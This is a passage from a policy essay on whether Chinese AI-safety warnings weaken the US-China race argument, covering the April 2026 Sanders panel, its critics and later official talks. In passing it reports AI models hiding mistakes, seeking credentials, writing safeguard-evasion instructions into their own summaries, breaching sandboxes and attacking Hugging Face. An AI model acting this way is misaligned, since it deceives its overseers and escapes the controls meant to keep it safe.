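Chinese failings support the race argument only if the United States is doing better, or would do better if China let it. In September 2026 President Trump was no keener on restraint than Beijing. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on the day of Guo's remarks, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that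 China's position was the same. According to Lee, neither government agreed to slow anything down.

An official in Beijing could use these statements to argue that China must race, because America's leaders dismiss the danger and Chinese restraint would only give them the lead. American scientists' signatures would do little to counter this argument, even though Bengio's American co-signers are as eminent as Yao's Chinese ones. Anyone who thinks Trump's words prove little about what America would accept in a serious negotiation has reason to be equally careful with Guo's words about China.

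China is ahead of the United States on compulsory rules. Chinese developers must register and test their models, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September, as Qi reports, that AI companies could regulate themselves. But the United States is ahead on research. Sheehan writes that technical work on frontier safety is long established there and newer in China. He thinks each country could learn from the other, although he does not want the United States to copy rules that restrict speech.

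American companies have also disclosed alarming failures. In September OpenAI described six incidents in which its models misbehaved, for example by hiding mistakes, seeking credentials or putting instructions for evading safeguards into their own summaries. AI Governance Institute's *AI Governance Weekly* (2026) reports that the company also promised a formal system for reporting such cases. Most Chinese releases lack this kind of openness, but SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure does not measure the difference between Chinese and American companies.

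Outside checks on AI companies remain incomplete in both China and the United States. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. DeepSeek, by comparison, paid for an outside evaluation and had no veto over the results. This shows that Western companies are not the only ones that submit to outside scrutiny, though one commissioned report does not make Chinese practice better than American practice.

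Neither country's systems stay safely inside the Beijing red lines. The AI Governance Institute refers to confirmed sandbox breaches by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did something similar. There are more American cases, which may reflect more capable models, wider use of agents or greater openness about failures. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of which country is more careful, since a company that looks for problems and reports them will appear to have more.

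China's example most weakens the race argument when that argument is used against mild regulation. China has required registration and testing for several years and has remained America's closest competitor, so it is hard to argue that such rules alone would give China the lead. Thorbecke concludes that China is "no longer a convincing excuse for inaction" in Washington. California's safety-testing bill, SB 1047, was closer to these Chinese rules than to a pause, although its tests for dangerous abilities may cost more than China's tests for forbidden opinions. The race argument is stronger against a long halt in frontier development, because China has so far adopted nothing close to one.

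## The April 2026 Capitol panel and whether such warnings persuade

Chinese scientists' fears and Chinese regulators' actions can weaken the race argument in Washington only if Americans believe what they hear about them. The clearest public test came on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel for an American audience with two of the Chinese signers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined by video from China. The other panelists were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and that anyone could watch it online. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists.

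### What Zeng and Xue said

In his opening remarks, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders also quoted Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Chinese scientist who was not present and who had warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He cited two joint texts that American nonprofits published in 2023, the letter asking for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but did not say that Zeng had signed both. He also did not mention the IDAIS statements, in which Chinese scientists had proposed specific red lines.

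Sanders then asked whether Hinton was exaggerating in giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, or Yao in speaking of "existential risks". Tegmark replied that they were "sugarcoating it". Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng agreed with the warnings but gave no number. He said that nobody yet had the scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and that this was why he, Xue and Tegmark had backed the October 2025 call to stop it. When Sanders asked whether uncontrolled AI could escape with "calamitous impacts", Zeng answered, "Yeah, that is what I said."

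Sanders never asked Xue whether the prominent warnings were overstated, but Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought they were not. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, called the event a "joint warning". Xue, who heads that institute, was more restrained at the event. He said that international efforts were falling short because the risks were very uncertain, technology changed faster than the rules, and geopolitics kept the major AI countries apart. He had signed a stronger statement in Beijing two years earlier, but the panel transcript does not support the claim that Xue, an adviser to China's cabinet, told the US Senate to fear extinction.

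Zeng said people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by failing to notice when and how to intervene because the systems process information too fast for anyone to spot the danger in time. He also doubted that perfectly safe AI was possible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that no formal method can settle every mathematical question. Their results do not rule out a proof that a particular system is safe, and the Beijing statement that Zeng signed lets developers offer such proofs. But his advice that researchers make systems as safe as they can "before we move up" does not depend on the mathematics.

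Zeng was also more hopeful than Krueger. Sanders quoted Zeng's line that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked what it meant. Zeng replied that AI was "a mirror". He said his institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human behavior. If people treated other animals better, he suggested, they might be able to teach a superintelligence to be "super altruistic". "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he added, and blamed the way developers currently design it. His message is less useful for arguing that America should slow AI development than the one Krueger and Tegmark gave.

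Xue responded to the race argument by saying that the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China were in an AI race. He saw a worldwide contest to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, because new inventions can displace an industry's leaders. This doesn't answer the argument very well, because a company that fears losing to any competitor has the same reason to hurry. More practically, he accepted that the rivalry was real and asked for "safe zones" within it, where scientists from both countries could work on safety standards and technical protocols.

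Asked what China does about AI risks, Xue said it tries to balance innovation and safety. Regulators act quickly, fix the gaps later, and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is in clear danger. He said the system had weaknesses but had supported China's progress in AI. An American skeptic could quote this as evidence that Chinese rules have not yet required much sacrifice.

Neither guest mentioned data centers or asked the United States to slow down alone. They had no authority to promise that Beijing would accept a limit, and they did not do so.

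The case against the race argument came mainly from the other two panelists. Krueger said the two replies he heard most often when he called for a slowdown were "what about China?" and that AI is inevitable. He thought Washington had never seriously asked Beijing to stop, so nobody could know that it would refuse. Tegmark argued that a deal would not need trust. If the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it, neither government wants to be first, and each can rely on the other's wish to survive. In the two-player game, this means racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Tegmark acknowledged that the argument works only once security officials in both capitals believe it.

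### Criticism of the speakers, the policy and the warning

Much of the criticism came before the panel's guests had said anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in advance that Sanders was inviting "foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* reports that he compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, for economic advice. Bessent also wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

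Fox News focused on the guests' ties to the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. He argued that China was shutting American companies out while Sanders wanted to give it "a seat at the table". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was milder. He respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated, and he did not want Americans to discuss them in partnership with the Communist Party.

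The conservative news site The Daily Wire went further in Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. The article described Tsinghua as working closely with China's government and military and linked the university to a 2018 hacking campaign against networks in Alaska. Neither claim is about anything Xue did. The article also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", and quotes Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense company Palantir, as saying that Beijing was "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

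Both men do have ties to the state, and Sanders disclosed them by reading out their committee posts when he introduced the two. Zeng's remark that scientists must keep a "very independent role" is in tension with those posts. But the ties help the race argument less than the critics supposed. If Zeng speaks for Beijing, then someone speaking for Beijing told an American senator that building superintelligence is too dangerous. If he speaks only for himself, his words reveal little about Chinese policy, but his ties also matter much less. Critics could still argue that Beijing sent him to say something it does not believe, but that would require evidence of deception, which a committee seat does not provide.

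Some later critics objected to any cooperation with China's government. Jack Butler, in the column that Power Line reprints, agreed that AI could make people more isolated and distrustful, but thought this was no reason to trust a government that uses the technology to repress minorities. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, complained that Sanders was taking lessons on AI ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights, with no advocates for democracy or privacy present. Sanders mentioned privacy in his opening remarks but asked neither Chinese guest about state surveillance. Although they could hardly have answered freely, an American who considers surveillance the main danger of AI had reason to find the discussion incomplete.

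The Washington Post's editorial board wrote in "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", in the line that Pekingnology quotes, that the two Chinese academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". This is a loose summary. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that were too fragmented to work well, and Zeng mentioned only that he had once briefed the Security Council. Xue instead proposed that American, Chinese and other scientists work together directly.

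Other critics' real target was the data center moratorium that Sanders had proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had called it "idiocy" weeks before the panel because he thought it would give China an edge. An industry lobbyist warned of "rationing access to digital services". In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, moved from the guests to the moratorium and then to foreign donations to groups that oppose data centers. He called the policy "surrender" and the two professors "top Chinese AI officials". These arguments about data centers do not contradict what Zeng said about superintelligence. But Sanders invited the two men a month after introducing the bill, which made it easy to treat them as its supporters.

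Few of these critics disputed the warning itself. Sobolik said briefly that Sanders's concerns were overstated. Stoll quoted David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the biggest risk was George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. None of them gave a reason to doubt Zeng's claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence safe.

Sanders had answered Bessent and Andreessen a few hours before the event. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The comparison addresses the complaint about foreigners but not the one about influence, because a president negotiating with a rival is not asking for advice on American law. Sanders also said that competition between the countries did not rule out cooperation on safety. The next day he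 asked how anyone could ignore leading scientists who said AI might escape human control, "with possible catastrophic results", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

### Official talks from May to November 2026

Two weeks after the panel, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders wrote on 11 May that the scientists at the Capitol had warned that the world was unprepared, and "that is why" he welcomed the talks. He wanted the presidents to let scientists share technical information and develop red lines, to ensure that AI models were safe, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

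The summit produced much less, and the two leaders signed nothing on AI guardrails. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together" on guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments but gave no date, and that Washington did not at first issue a similar statement.

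Sanders made stronger demands after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He called for an AI pause in an open letter to Silicon Valley, then argued in a Fox News op-ed that Trump and Xi should agree to an international one, according to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*. On 20 September, Sanders (2026) called a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence "the deal of the century".

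That same Sunday, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua called the wider trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the dialogue would cover both the risks and the benefits of AI. The White House expected it to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

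On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that Trump had directed the dialogue. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government warned about a runaway system needs to know whom to call and what the other side will do.

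AI was already expected to come up at the summit before the panel met, so the panel may not have contributed to Bessent's shift from mocking the idea of consulting Chinese experts in April to proposing a joint alert system by September. Sanders told the panel he had been "surprised and delighted" to read the week before that the presidents would discuss AI safety. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent in late April described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems, so he was probably paying attention to the danger while he was attacking Sanders's guests.

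He did not give up the race argument either. On 8 September he said that America could not pause because the Chinese would not, and twelve days later he offered the alert system. The two positions are compatible because an alert channel helps both countries even if they are racing, just as rival airlines benefit from sharing reports of faulty engines.

Beijing had its own reasons to talk. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Chinese officials had begun to worry about American companies building powerful hacking tools and withholding them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Officials could worry about this without believing that AI might cause extinction or being encouraged by Zeng or Xue. But Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster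 warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. She wanted the two governments to keep AI safety separate from trade, so that neither could use the risk of catastrophe as a bargaining chip.

The panel may have had a small effect that does not appear in the public record. It might have made AI safety more familiar in Congress, or made cooperation harder by linking it to a socialist senator whom the White House dislikes. The talks would probably have gone ahead either way, so they are very weak evidence that the Chinese guests persuaded anyone.

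### Whether Chinese warnings change American minds

An opponent changing position would be a better sign of persuasion, but Rosen became more critical. In July, after OpenAI had reported the covert Chinese accounts that attacked data centers, Rosen called Sanders's efforts "even more reprehensible", while acknowledging that the accounts had little effect. The news hardened Rosen's view even though neither Zeng nor Xue had any known part in that operation.

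In August the headline of Salon's *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026) suggested that his colleagues were largely unpersuaded too. On 17 September Marc Thiessen repeated a strong form of the race argument in his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). He quoted Chris Brose, the president of the defense company Anduril, who argued that better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. If Brose is right, a country that restrains AI on its own takes a very large risk, and a reader would need far more than two professors' testimony before accepting it.

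The progressive activists in the room were a poor test of whether such warnings persuade, since they needed little convincing. Americans who worry about AI but distrust China would be a better test, and many of them are on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have proposed restricting its use in fields such as medicine and banking. Tegmark joked at the panel about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition", but conservatives can share Zeng's fear and still reject working with his government. Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

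Some campaigners have adapted to this. Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. He told Axios that the Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary and that Washington should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength". A campaigner with this message could still cite Chinese scientists' fears as intelligence about what a rival wants, and listeners wouldn't have to like or trust the scientists.

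Tegmark also told the panel that about 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. That is weak evidence of how they view competition with China, because few people would endorse anything "uncontrolled", and a person can oppose such a race while believing that Beijing will run it anyway. Gregory Ferenstein and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley polled people on a question closer to the policy dispute. They found that 77% of technology founders wanted the fastest possible AI progress, but only about half of Republicans and about 30% of Democrats did, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Domino Theory quotes. If those figures are right, about half of Republicans did not choose the fastest possible development, and some of them might support a joint limit, though the question did not mention one.

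Neither poll measures the effect of the messenger, either. The experiments on surprising messengers described earlier used American politicians and news outlets, and a scientist from a rival country may have a different effect. Listeners sometimes think less of a proposal simply because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A warning from Yao could therefore convince Americans that the Chinese are worried while making them warier of any deal the Chinese want.

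An experiment could separate these effects by randomly dividing a large sample of Americans into three groups. One group would read a warning from Yao, another would read the same text attributed to Bengio, and the third would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then be asked how dangerous they think AI is, whether they expect China to hold back if America does, and whether they support limits on both countries or on America alone.

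Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint limits have the support of 40% of the group that read nothing, 48% of Bengio's readers and 44% of Yao's. Yao's warning would have persuaded some people, though fewer than Bengio's. If only 36% of Yao's readers supported joint limits, his warning would have backfired. Even then, it might have raised the share who think China would hold back, and the race argument depends on whether people believe that. A rise in support for limits on America alone would be worrying for a different reason, because it would mean that readers had taken Yao's fear as a promise of Chinese restraint.

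The researchers should also tell half of Yao's readers that he works at a state university and has received a letter of praise from Xi. This would test the critics' favorite objection. The information might make him seem less honest, but it might also make his fear seem more likely to reach China's leaders.

Attacks on the messengers may not persuade many people either. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that telling Americans who dislike AI that the Communist Party paid for their opinions "is not a winning political message". Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to technology executives, has been paying influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China", according to a Wired report that Domino Theory quotes. Any effect of a one-evening panel would have to compete with this months-long campaign, which sends the opposite message.
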